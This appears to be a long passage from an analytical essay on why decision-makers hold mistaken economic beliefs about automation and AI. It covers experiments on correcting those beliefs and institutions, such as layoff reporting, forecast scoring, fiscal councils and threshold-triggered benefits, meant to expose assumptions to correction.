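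The fear had some basis, since unemployment had averaged 5.7% in 1963 even though the economy was growing. Later in 1964 Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, several trade union leaders and the head of IBM.

The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, appeared in February 1966. It found that growth in output per hour had risen from about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War to about 3% afterwards, an increase too small to call a revolution. It attributed persistent unemployment mainly to demand growing too slowly. If output per worker rises by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, output has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment from rising. If output grows by only 3.5%, unemployment will therefore rise, and people may blame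 the machines. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but accepted that the people who lost those jobs needed help.

The commission recommended using taxes and government spending to keep demand growing, and creating public jobs for people who could not find work. It also proposed two years of free education beyond high school, a computerised system for matching people to vacancies, and a minimum income for poor families. The minimum income was a milder version of the memorandum's main remedy. The commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but supported this measure as a way to reduce poverty.

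Events supported the commission. After a large tax cut in 1964, unemployment fell to 3.8% in 1966. The military draft and spending on the Vietnam War also reduced unemployment, so the fall cannot be attributed to the tax cut alone. But automation continued throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was already making workers unnecessary.

The inquiry was a sensible response to an uncertain threat, but it may not have prevented a mistake. Unemployment had already fallen by the time the report appeared, which reduced the pressure to act. The United States never adopted a general income guarantee. The commission's conclusion also depended on machines being unable to do most of the new jobs, which may not be true of AI.

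### Why remembered disasters are a biased sample

Historians study the Depression and the one-child policy because they went badly. Mistaken beliefs that did no harm attract much less attention, which makes mistaken beliefs look more dangerous than they are. Suppose that governments and companies make 1,000 large decisions, 400 of them based on a mistaken economic belief:

| | Ended in disaster | Did not |
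|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | 40 | 360 |
| Sound belief | 60 | 540 |

A historian examining the 100 disasters would find a mistaken belief behind 40 of them and could write a convincing account of each. Yet the mistakes made no difference, because one decision in ten ended badly whether the belief was mistaken or sound. The historian would need the right-hand column to discover this, and it is mostly unrecorded. In practice the bias may be worse, because investigators look harder for mistakes after a disaster. Congress, for example, would not have made Greenspan explain his view of the world in October 2008 if the banks had been healthy.

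The best protection against choosing cases by their outcome is a comparison that includes cases that turned out well. The study of the two reserve banks in Mississippi, the comparisons of countries that left the gold standard at different times, the twelve-country study of retirement and the study of bankers' homes all include such cases. Greenspan's testimony and the one-child policy deserve less weight as evidence of how often mistaken beliefs cause harm, because each is a single case that people know about because of how it ended.

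Hindsight also makes reasonable judgements look foolish, such as the bank's estimate of a 5% chance of a housing meltdown. Lucas pointed out that the occurrence of a crisis does not show what probability analysts should have given it. By 2005 the United States had gone about 33 years without a national fall in house prices over a full year. A standard rule for events that have never happened puts the chance of such a fall in the next year at 1 in 35, and the chance of at least one in the next three years at about 8%. The meltdown scenario needed falls in three consecutive years, so 5% was higher than that record alone implied. The analysts' mistake was to rely on that record when prices had just risen unusually fast and inflation-adjusted prices had often fallen. Even so, Cheng and colleagues concede that someone who reasoned well from everything the bankers knew might still have missed the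 bubble.

Whether decision-makers ignored a warning is a poor basis for judging them, because almost every large decision has critics. People mostly remember the critics who turned out to be right, such as Keynes, who warned Britain about gold, and Gramlich, who raised abusive lending with Greenspan. In 1964 distinguished people warned Johnson about the most important technology of the day, and they were wrong about what it would do to jobs in the years that followed.

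## Why the errors persist, and what experiments on correcting them found

People often keep a mistaken economic belief long after evidence against it becomes available. For example, Song Jian showed China's leaders projections in which the country's birth rate stopped falling, even though it had more than halved in the previous ten years. Mistakes about AI may be even harder to correct, because AI succeeds and fails at different things from people and changes quickly.

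### Judging AI by what people find hard

People assume that an AI that can solve a difficult equation can also add up a shopping bill. This is almost certainly true of a person, but the inference is much less reliable for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make it using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no better on problems that people find easy than on problems they find hard. The 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on the hard ones. When they saw it fail an easy problem, they lowered their opinion of it more than when it failed a hard one.

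A second experiment tested whether practice would correct the habit. The 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones.

| Who does the problems | Success on easy problems | Success on hard problems | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
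|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of them | 78% | 23% | 10.1 |
| AI does all of them | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 14.4 |

Splitting the work was best, but many participants gave all of it to AI. They did so in 34% of cases when the AI had a name and a human manner, and in 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box". An executive who has watched a friendly chatbot pass a professional exam could similarly assume it can handle the simple parts of the job without checks.

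The habit can also make people expect too little of AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some wrong answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. After the human-like mistakes, 49% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% after the bizarre ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, but parents who turned down the link were unlikely to find that out.

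ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and current models would solve nearly all of these problems, so the specific mistakes in the experiment would do little harm today. But the habit behind them still matters wherever AI does one part of a job much better than another.

### Reading figures to suit an opinion

People also misread evidence that contradicts their politics. Christensen and Moynihan describe how people, including politicians, play down information that doesn't support the conclusion they want. An experiment with 954 Danish city councillors in 2014 measured how strong this tendency can be.

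Suppose 168 of 200 parents are satisfied with one school, and 225 of 300 with another. The second school has more satisfied parents, but the first has the higher rate, 84% compared with 75%. The councillors saw invented figures with these two rates and had to say which school did better. When the schools were labelled A and B, about three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When the labels were "public" and "private", the answers depended on what councillors thought of private companies providing public services.

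A similar test used figures about road maintenance. Across the two tests, 84% to 98% of the most committed councillors answered correctly when the figures supported their side, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures contradicted it. Members of the public did about as badly. The schools question was only which school did better in the figures shown, so a councillor with good reasons to trust public schools could answer it correctly and still sensibly doubt a surprising result.

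More evidence didn't reduce the bias. In a third test, some councillors saw one set of figures and others saw five, all supporting the same conclusion. When the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between its supporters and opponents was 28 percentage points with one set and 50 with five, mainly because people who already agreed with the figures answered more accurately when they saw more of them. The widening was statistically reliable only in this case, so it is less certain than the bias itself.

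A briefing that cites many studies on AI and jobs may therefore do little to correct the beliefs of legislators who have already taken a side. The local American officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected similar economic effects from AI regardless of party, so there may still be time to inform them before their beliefs divide along party lines.

### Asking an AI

Decision-makers increasingly form their views with help from AI. The consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%).

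These figures don't measure whether AI makes policymakers' beliefs more accurate. A policymaker whose perspective AI "informs" may have read a neutral summary of a bill or asked it for arguments to support a vote.

Experiments in personal finance suggest that either result is possible. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that people who followed GPT-5.2's advice would move closer to what economic theory recommends, with larger savings buffers and more diversified investments. But the advice depended on how people asked. Men and women received different recommendations about how much to hold in shares, and two thirds of that difference came from differences in their prompts.

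*The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market, but the chatbot also strengthened their tendency to seek confirmation of what they already believed. Even an unbiased chatbot can have this effect, because the user chooses the question. A legislator's aide will get evidence that AI will create jobs or evidence that it will destroy them, depending on which the aide asks for.

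Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research in which an ordinary chatbot corrected financial misconceptions no better than a text box prompting people to reflect on why they held them. AI systems built to correct such misconceptions did so, and the effect lasted. So AI could help policymakers avoid economic mistakes, but a general-purpose assistant probably won't unless they ask it to challenge them.

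### Managers who watched a video about job losses

Information experiments are the best way to find out whether correcting a belief changes a decision. Researchers give randomly chosen people a fact or an argument, then compare their beliefs and plans with those of a control group. Two such experiments have tested people who decide whether firms adopt AI and whom they hire.

For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,995 managers online in November 2025, about half in the United States and half in Britain. Each supervised at least one person. The managers were mostly enthusiastic about AI. More than half expected it to complement workers, and only 13% expected it to displace them.

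Each manager then watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave the control group neutral facts about AI companies. Afterwards the managers answered questions about their plans for AI and staffing.

The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which show how widely people's answers vary. An effect of −0.4 means the average manager who saw the video scored lower than about 66% of the control group.

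| Outcome | Effect of the job-loss video | Effect of the productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt or expand AI | −0.40 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to argue for more AI | −0.44 | No significant effect |
| Expected change in number of staff | −0.2 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | About zero | No significant effect |

The productivity video probably had so little effect because most managers already believed its message. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the video raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

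The effects of the job-loss video are harder to explain. Managers who saw it wanted fewer staff, but they also wanted less AI, even though learning that AI can replace workers should have made them want more. They thought AI had fewer benefits and more risks, which accounts for about 70% of the fall in plans to adopt it but little of the fall in staffing plans. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the video may have made managers feel more uncertain in general. A manager unsure what the team will need in two years has a reason to put off both buying software and hiring.

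Self-interest may also have influenced the managers. A middle manager whose team shrinks can lose status or even their job, even when the firm's owners gain. Watching the video may have reminded managers of this risk without improving their understanding of economics.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the managers ended up with more accurate beliefs, because each video presented only the research on one side. The experiment also measured their plans just after a two-minute video, and nobody checked what they later did. If the effect is real and lasting, though, campaigners who publicise AI's threat to jobs could slow its adoption and discourage hiring, which would hurt the workers they want to protect.

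### Tax advisers who saw an official automation score

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) followed up on what people did. They emailed the tax advisers on Germany's official register between November 2024 and April 2025, and analysed answers from 1,736 of them. Most ran small firms, and the median firm had nine employees.

The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could already be automated. A computer then showed three randomly chosen groups how their estimates compared with official scores from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. One group saw the scores for two lower-skilled occupations, another saw those for two higher-skilled ones, and the third saw all four. A control group saw only its own estimates.

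| Occupation | Official score | Advisers who guessed lower | Average rise in estimate after seeing all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The change in beliefs led advisers to expect profits to grow by an extra 2.6 percentage points and revenue by an extra 1.6, but wages by only 0.3. The share planning to adopt AI tools rose by 9.4 points, from about 71%, and the share planning more staff training rose by about 5 points. Their plans to hire and dismiss people didn't change significantly.

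Brüll and colleagues then checked whether the firms had advertised jobs between April and August 2025. About 1.3% of the control group had, and the information raised this by an estimated 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to +0.50. The interval rules out a fall of more than about 15% in the share of firms advertising, but not a rise of more than a third, so it only partly supports their conclusion that even moderate effects are ruled out. Four months is also a short time for a small firm to decide that it needs fewer clerks.

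### Why the advisers kept their clerks

An adviser can believe that software can do more of a clerk's work and still have good reasons to keep the clerk. Suppose an office has five clerks who serve 200 clients, each paying €1,000 a year. New software saves every clerk 10% of their time. Serving the same clients would now take four and a half clerks, so dismissing one would leave the office short-staffed. If other clients are waiting, the five clerks can serve 222 and bring in about €22,000 more a year.

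German tax advisers were in roughly this position. The law fixes prices for many of their services, so faster work doesn't force them to charge less. It also requires a licensed adviser for some filings, which limits competition from software. There were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so a firm that dismissed a clerk might struggle to hire another. Some advisers also wrote that clients wanted personal explanations and someone to deal with the shoebox of receipts they brought in at the end of the year.

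None of this would protect clerks in an industry with falling prices and no waiting customers, so an employer's beliefs about machines aren't enough to predict whom the employer will hire.

The information made German advisers keener to adopt AI, whereas the job-loss video made American and British managers less keen. This may be because three quarters of the advisers were self-employed and would keep the extra profit, while most middle managers would not. But the two groups also worked in different industries and countries and saw different information, so we can't be sure that this explains the difference.

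### What a score of 100% means

Brüll and colleagues' claim that employers "systematically underestimate" automation is true only if the official scores are right. The agency's researchers calculate an occupation's score by dividing the number of core tasks a machine could perform by the total number of core tasks, so every task counts equally. If a machine can do three of an occupation's four core tasks, the score is 75%, even if the fourth task takes up 70% of an employee's time and the machine can therefore do only 30% of the work.

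The weights make no difference for tax clerks, who score 100%. But the score leaves out tasks such as calming a worried client or noticing that a receipt is missing. It also measures what is technically possible, regardless of whether the technology is affordable or a firm could easily reorganise around it. Anyone who answered below 100% counted as underestimating, though an experienced employer might well have had good grounds for a lower answer.

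The scores contain useful information, since occupations with higher scores have had slower employment growth on average. They could also be too low for the more skilled occupations, because the researchers collected them in November 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since. The advisers moved only part of the way towards the scores, which may have been sensible given that the scores were informative but imperfect. Unless a benchmark is right, an experiment that moves people towards it can't show that their beliefs became more accurate.

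### Brazilian mayors and a cheap policy

Better evidence that information can change policy comes from outside AI. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities to run an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention. They invited a randomly chosen 881 to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes.

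Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their towns sent such letters. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability that a town sent them by 10 percentage points. Because only 38% of the invited mayors attended, an invitation raised it by about 4 points on average.

The mayors may have responded so well because sending reminder letters is cheap and simple, brings in money, and draws few objections from voters. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked too. A mayor who learned that a popular policy was harmful would face a harder choice, as would an AI company that learned its safety testing was inadequate.

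Hjort and colleagues tested how research changes beliefs in a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and many of them then saw the result of a real study. On average, these officials moved their estimates towards the result, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. The researchers found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their views, though the test wasn't very precise. The topic may explain the contrast with the Danish councillors, because programmes for young children divide politicians less than private schools do.

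### Good news and small studies

Officials who accept evidence can still give it the wrong weight. Suppose an official expects a retraining scheme to raise earnings by 10%, and a trial finds a rise of only 2%. If the official's guess and the trial are equally uncertain, the best new estimate is halfway between them, at 6%. A larger trial with a quarter of the guess's variance should get 80% of the weight, which gives an estimate of 3.6%. A smaller trial with four times the guess's variance should get only 20%, which gives an estimate of 8.4%.

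Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how well people update their beliefs. Their participants were mainly policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers at workshops run by two development banks. At the start, the policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than the researchers had, and were more confident in those expectations, although they knew less about the programmes.

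When participants saw results, they responded more to good news than to bad news and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Someone with both biases could expect a programme's effect to be almost 10% larger than someone who weighed the same evidence correctly would. They would also be overconfident, because their range of likely effects would be 31% too narrow. The researchers at the workshops were about as biased as the policymakers, so expertise does not reliably prevent these errors.

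Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a confidence interval. The same could be true for AI. For example, an official might be more likely to treat a risk report with caution after reading that its conclusion rests on a survey of 16 staff than after reading a page of statistics. But the experiment measured only beliefs, and nobody knows whether better presentation would have changed any policy.

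Correcting a belief can also make policymakers less interested in further testing. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme accepted the disappointing evidence but then wanted fewer experiments. An official who reacts the same way to evidence about AI might correct one mistake but stop looking for others.

### Teaching officials to judge evidence

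Giving people a fact corrects one belief at most. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021), Mehmood, Naseer and Chen tried to improve how officials judge evidence in general. They worked with the academy that trains Pakistan's deputy ministers, senior civil servants chosen by competitive examination. They used a lottery to give each official either a textbook on telling causes from correlations or a self-help book. The officials then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote essays about it and discussed how to apply it. The course counted towards their graduation, so they had a reason to take it seriously.

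Some months later, the officials chose between two policies the government was considering, treating children for intestinal worms or building computer labs in schools. They then read a summary of a randomised trial that had found long-run benefits from the worm treatment, and chose again. The share choosing the treatment rose from 40% to 80% among officials who had studied the textbook, but did not rise among the untrained officials.

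The trained officials changed their choice only if they had expected smaller benefits than the trial found, which is how people should respond to such evidence. They probably didn't do it to please the researchers, who had suggested choosing the computer labs. They also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and public policy exams that the researchers hadn't set. But their policy choice was part of the experiment, so it is weaker evidence of changed behaviour than the letters Brazilian towns actually sent.

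The Brazilian mayors responded to research without taking a long course, but their session began with an explanation of how researchers test whether a policy works. A short lesson of that kind may be enough when the policy is simple, but officials probably need more for a complicated subject such as AI.

This kind of training would help officials most with questions a trial can answer, such as whether an AI tool helps civil servants process claims faster. No trial can show what happens to wages when AI does most of a country's work, or what a country gains by building AGI first. The trained officials in Pakistan were willing to pay four times as much public money for randomised trials, but only half as much for correlational data. Most of the early evidence on AI and jobs is correlational, including the payroll records that show fewer young people in exposed occupations. An official who ignored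 those records while waiting for a trial could miss the warning.

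## Institutions that expose economic assumptions to correction

Training can help officials judge evidence, but how soon there is any evidence to judge depends on the decision. A firm that dismisses too many support staff hears from its customers within months and can usually rehire. An investor who overestimates AI's profits may not find out for several years, until a borrower fails to repay. A government that races towards AGI because it has misjudged a rival may discover its mistake only after an accident. If nothing goes wrong, it may never find out, because nobody can observe what the rival would have done had the government held back.

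Firms can also make mistakes that take years to show. Researcher Justin Heck told senators in July that a company can gain efficiency at first while "inadvertently dismantling the pipeline that produces its own future supervisors" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026).

Mistaken economic beliefs can last for years despite quick feedback. Fed officials saw new inflation figures every month in the 1970s, but it took eight years and a new chairman for them to give up the belief that tight money was useless. Institutions can help by producing evidence sooner or making it harder to explain away.

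### Counting the jobs that AI replaces

Since 2025, New York has asked employers to state in their mass-layoff notices whether AI was a reason. No notice cited AI in the first year, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet in the first eleven months of 2026, American employers publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts. Perhaps few of those cuts were in New York, but employers may also be more willing to attribute cuts to AI when addressing investors than in a legal document. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, says the notices don't cite AI because employers lack guidance on what counts as an AI-related layoff. Connecticut introduced a similar requirement in October, and California's starts in July 2027.

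Congress is considering several national versions, which The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* compares.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make employers report layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining that are substantially due to AI | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
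| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Add AI questions to federal surveys, and make mass-layoff notices estimate AI's share of the losses | Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Collect voluntary reports from employers on how their workers use AI | With a Senate committee |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Create a commission to study AI's economic effects and recommend policy | Introduced by March 2026 |

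PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI’s Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026) reports that Congress had enacted no significant law on AI and jobs by March. The Clarity Act was still a bill in early December. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the Workforce Transparency Act, which doesn't call for employers to report how many jobs AI has eliminated.

Employers may not be able to tell which layoffs AI caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* expresses doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Suppose a firm's sales fall and it dismisses 50 clerks, using AI to do their remaining work. It would have kept them all if sales had held up, and it would also have kept them all without AI, because somebody had to do the work. The firm could truthfully attribute all 50 layoffs to either AI or falling sales.

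Liya Palagashvili, a labour policy researcher at George Mason University, suggested a better method at the July hearing. Officials would ask firms whether they use AI, and then link the answers to records of hiring and wages. If employment grows by 1% at firms that use AI and by 3% at similar firms that don't, the gap is evidence of an effect, even if no employer reported or noticed one. It isn't proof, because firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways. The method would also detect hiring freezes, which layoff notices miss. That matters because, as Palagashvili told the senators, the figures for young workers so far look more like slower hiring than layoffs.

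Such data could correct a legislator who thinks AI has already destroyed millions of jobs, or one who thinks it has destroyed none, but they would be much less useful for correcting beliefs about its effect on jobs in 2035.

### Publishing the numbers behind a claim

Other people can correct an estimate more easily if its author has shown the working. Acemoglu, for example, calculated a 0.7% gain in productivity by multiplying 5% of output by a 14% saving. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI's recent acceleration had surprised him and that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. If those tasks also make up 10% of output and the saving on each is unchanged, the estimate doubles to 1.4%. Outsiders can't update SpaceX's market size estimate of $28.5 trillion in this way, because they can only guess where the number came from.

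A disclosure rule could make companies that sell shares break such numbers into parts. Suppose a company starts with $30 trillion of wages and assumes that AI will do 20% of the work at 25% of the wage. It also expects to win 30% of the sales and keep 20% of its revenue as profit. Its yearly profit would be

$30 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.20 = $90 billion

An investor who expects competition to push the price down to 10% of the wage can change that number and get $36 billion, or less if the profit margin shrinks too. The rule would expose a company that had simply added up today's salaries. It wouldn't reveal a mistake that the company and its investors share, and a company could make the disclosure useless by giving very wide ranges.

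Claims about layoffs could get the same treatment. The PREPARE Act would have employers describe the AI they used and estimate its share of the job losses. The Conference Board already advises companies to record the assumptions they use when they attribute staffing changes to AI. An executive who expects to show that record to others has a reason not to blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales.

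### Scoring forecasts afterwards

People who write down a probability can't claim later that they expected the outcome all along. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 10%. People can therefore expect their best score when they report what they think, which makes the score useful for separating beliefs from statements made for effect.

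In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which would give the two groups Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One result is weak evidence, but across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%.

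The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast for its 2024 cost was $3.50 a kilogram, but the real cost was $7.50. So an official can't fix expert forecasts by assuming that all technology will arrive sooner than the experts think.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster past 84% of the group. But a median can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, and both groups underestimated AI. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. A finance ministry could publish such an extrapolation beside its experts' forecast and ask the experts to explain the difference.

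Scoring works much less well for the beliefs that matter most in an AI race. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was not clearly related to people's views on long-run risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, and that the wording of a question can change the answers substantially.

Junior hiring is a better subject for forecasts because the results come in regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records predictions for 2026, 2030 and 2040 of the share of new hires at 15 top technology companies who have at most a year's experience. The median expert expects this share to stay close to its present low level. Executives who stop hiring juniors could record their own forecasts, and boards could review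 them before approving the next cut in junior hiring.

AI may also help catch mistakes before a policy starts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models predict the results of economic studies from the researchers' advance plans. Across 3,068 results from 39 papers, the models' predictions were substantially more accurate than assuming no effect or the average effect in other papers, and their stated uncertainty was also about right. A legislator could use such a forecast to question an optimistic claim about a retraining scheme. However, the studies concern particular programmes, so they don't test whether a model can predict AI's effects on a whole economy.

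### Independent checks on official projections

Governments have a reason to forecast too much growth, because optimistic forecasts make their spending plans look affordable. Many countries therefore have a fiscal council, an independent body that checks official forecasts or writes them itself. The IMF counted 54 of these councils at the end of 2024.

An OECD summary (2026) cites three studies in which councils reduced errors and bias in government forecasts. The benefit seems clearer for budgets than for growth. In older data from 27 European Union countries, growth forecasts were too optimistic on average with or without a council, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically reliable. Errors in forecasts of the budget balance before interest were about one percentage point of GDP smaller where there was a council, though that estimate was uncertain too. A likely reason is that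 many people forecast growth, so a government looks foolish if its forecast is far from theirs, while only the government knows the details of its budget.

Independent checks on AI would probably do the most good where companies hold information that nobody else has, such as how much AI speeds up their own research. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest existing example. But METR depends on Anthropic for access and can't publish everything it sees. A public body with a legal right to see and publish such evidence would be a stronger check.

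An independent council can still be slow to change its assumptions. In its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), Britain's council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), compares the forecasts it made one, two and five years ahead with what happened in 2024–25, and looks for persistent bias. Yet in October 2025, *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) pointed out that the OBR hadn't significantly changed its view of long-run productivity growth for eight years. If a council overestimates growth by 0.3 percentage points a year for that long, its forecast of output ends up about 2.4% too high. With taxes at 40% of output, the government then collects less revenue than it expected, by about 1% of output.

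In November 2025, the OBR lowered its forecast for productivity growth to 0.7% in 2026 and 1.0% by 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). It may have replaced a forecast that was too high with one that is too low. Thwaites and Christensen thought the latest data were, if anything, slightly encouraging. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* quotes two economists who thought productivity could recover, partly because of AI.

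Politicians also put pressure on such bodies. *Treasury pressing OBR over growth plan amid tension over downgrade* (Stewart, 2025) reported that before the OBR cut its forecast, Treasury officials pressed it to count the benefits of the government's growth plans. The government faced up to £30 billion of tax rises or spending cuts if the forecast fell. The OBR lowered it anyway, which is some evidence that it is independent. Elsewhere, a council may only give the appearance of independent scrutiny. VoxEU describes an index that rates councils on features such as whether they have a broad mandate. But good formal rules aren't enough, and the IMF's database records only councils' legal powers, not how they work in practice. A council on AI would be especially easy for the industry to capture because many of the people who understand the technology, including the leaders of the Fed's task force,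 work for companies that sell it.

Governments can also ignore good advice. The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) reports that just over a quarter of the European Union's fiscal councils, surveyed in the winter of 2025–26, thought their country was likely to keep fully to its 2026 spending target. A council can't make a minister act, but after a public warning the minister can't claim ignorance. If the minister goes ahead anyway, voters have better grounds for blaming incentives rather than a mistaken belief.

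### Rehearsing choices that can't be undone

In a scenario exercise, officials receive news from an imagined future and have to decide what to do. Suppose they learn that a foreign company has apparently skipped its safety tests. Those who want to match it must explain how they know the report is true, and they may discover that nobody in the government is responsible for checking. Such exercises are useful for decisions about an AI race because real feedback could come too late.

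An exercise reveals assumptions but can't test them, because the organisers decide what happens next. If the organisers believe that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, the officials who race will win the game. Running the exercise again with only a small first-mover advantage would show whether the officials' choices depended on that belief. Using several scenarios also reduces the risk that a vivid story about one disaster simply unsettles officials, as the video about job losses may have unsettled managers.

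There is little evidence on whether AI exercises improve later decisions. Researchers could test this as they did with Brazil's mayors, by inviting a random half of the interested agencies and checking a year later what both groups had done. Until someone runs such a test, exercises are better for finding gaps in a plan than for choosing between forecasts.

### Policies that suit more than one forecast

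A government can also depend less on forecasts by choosing policies that do reasonably well under several of them. Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically when joblessness rises come closer to this than a tax on automation, which helps only if layoffs destroy demand that nothing else replaces. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

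An invented example shows the advantage. Suppose that AI will displace either few workers or many, and that a government can choose between doing nothing, running a large support programme from the start, and preparing one that starts only if job losses pass a threshold. The table gives the total cost of each option, including hardship that the government fails to prevent.

| Policy | AI displaces few workers | AI displaces many workers |
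|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $300 billion |
| Run the programme from the start | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Start it at a threshold | $5 billion | $145 billion |

The threshold policy costs $5 billion to keep ready. If many workers lose their jobs, the programme costs another $100 billion, and people suffer $40 billion of hardship before it begins. Doing nothing is best if AI displaces few workers, and starting at once is best if it displaces many. If those were the only two options, the right choice would depend on whether the chance of mass displacement exceeds one in three, which economists can't settle. The threshold policy has the lowest expected cost for any chance between about 3% and 68%, so a legislator who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 60% can vote for the same bill. The programme would also start without another vote, so a later government would have to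 repeal the law to ignore the warning.

A threshold based only on unemployment can miss mass displacement. The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work, so the economists in Karger's survey expected it to be only 6% even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. At that rate, Wyden's bill wouldn't extend benefits to 52 weeks. In the example, a threshold that wasn't reached during mass displacement would bring the total cost to $305 billion, slightly more than doing nothing. A better threshold would also count a fall in the share of adults with jobs, adjusted for ageing.

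Thresholds don't remove the danger of waiting for data. Suppose AI displaces 0.5% of workers this year and the rate doubles every year. If officials need a year to measure it and Congress needs two more to pass a law, AI will be displacing 4% of workers a year when help arrives, eight times the rate Congress saw in the data. Jason Goldman, a former White House official, recalled watching "policy arrive years after the consequences did" with internet platforms. His statement supported Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which would tax the industry to pay for training and support. Congress can avoid much of this delay by passing the law now and tying its spending to later data.

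Some precautions against an AI race also work under more than one forecast. Inspections, for example, are useful whether the first-mover prize is large or small. A benefit programme can start after the first job losses, but a safeguard against an irreversible release has to take effect before any harm occurs, so its threshold has to depend on what the AI can do in tests before release.
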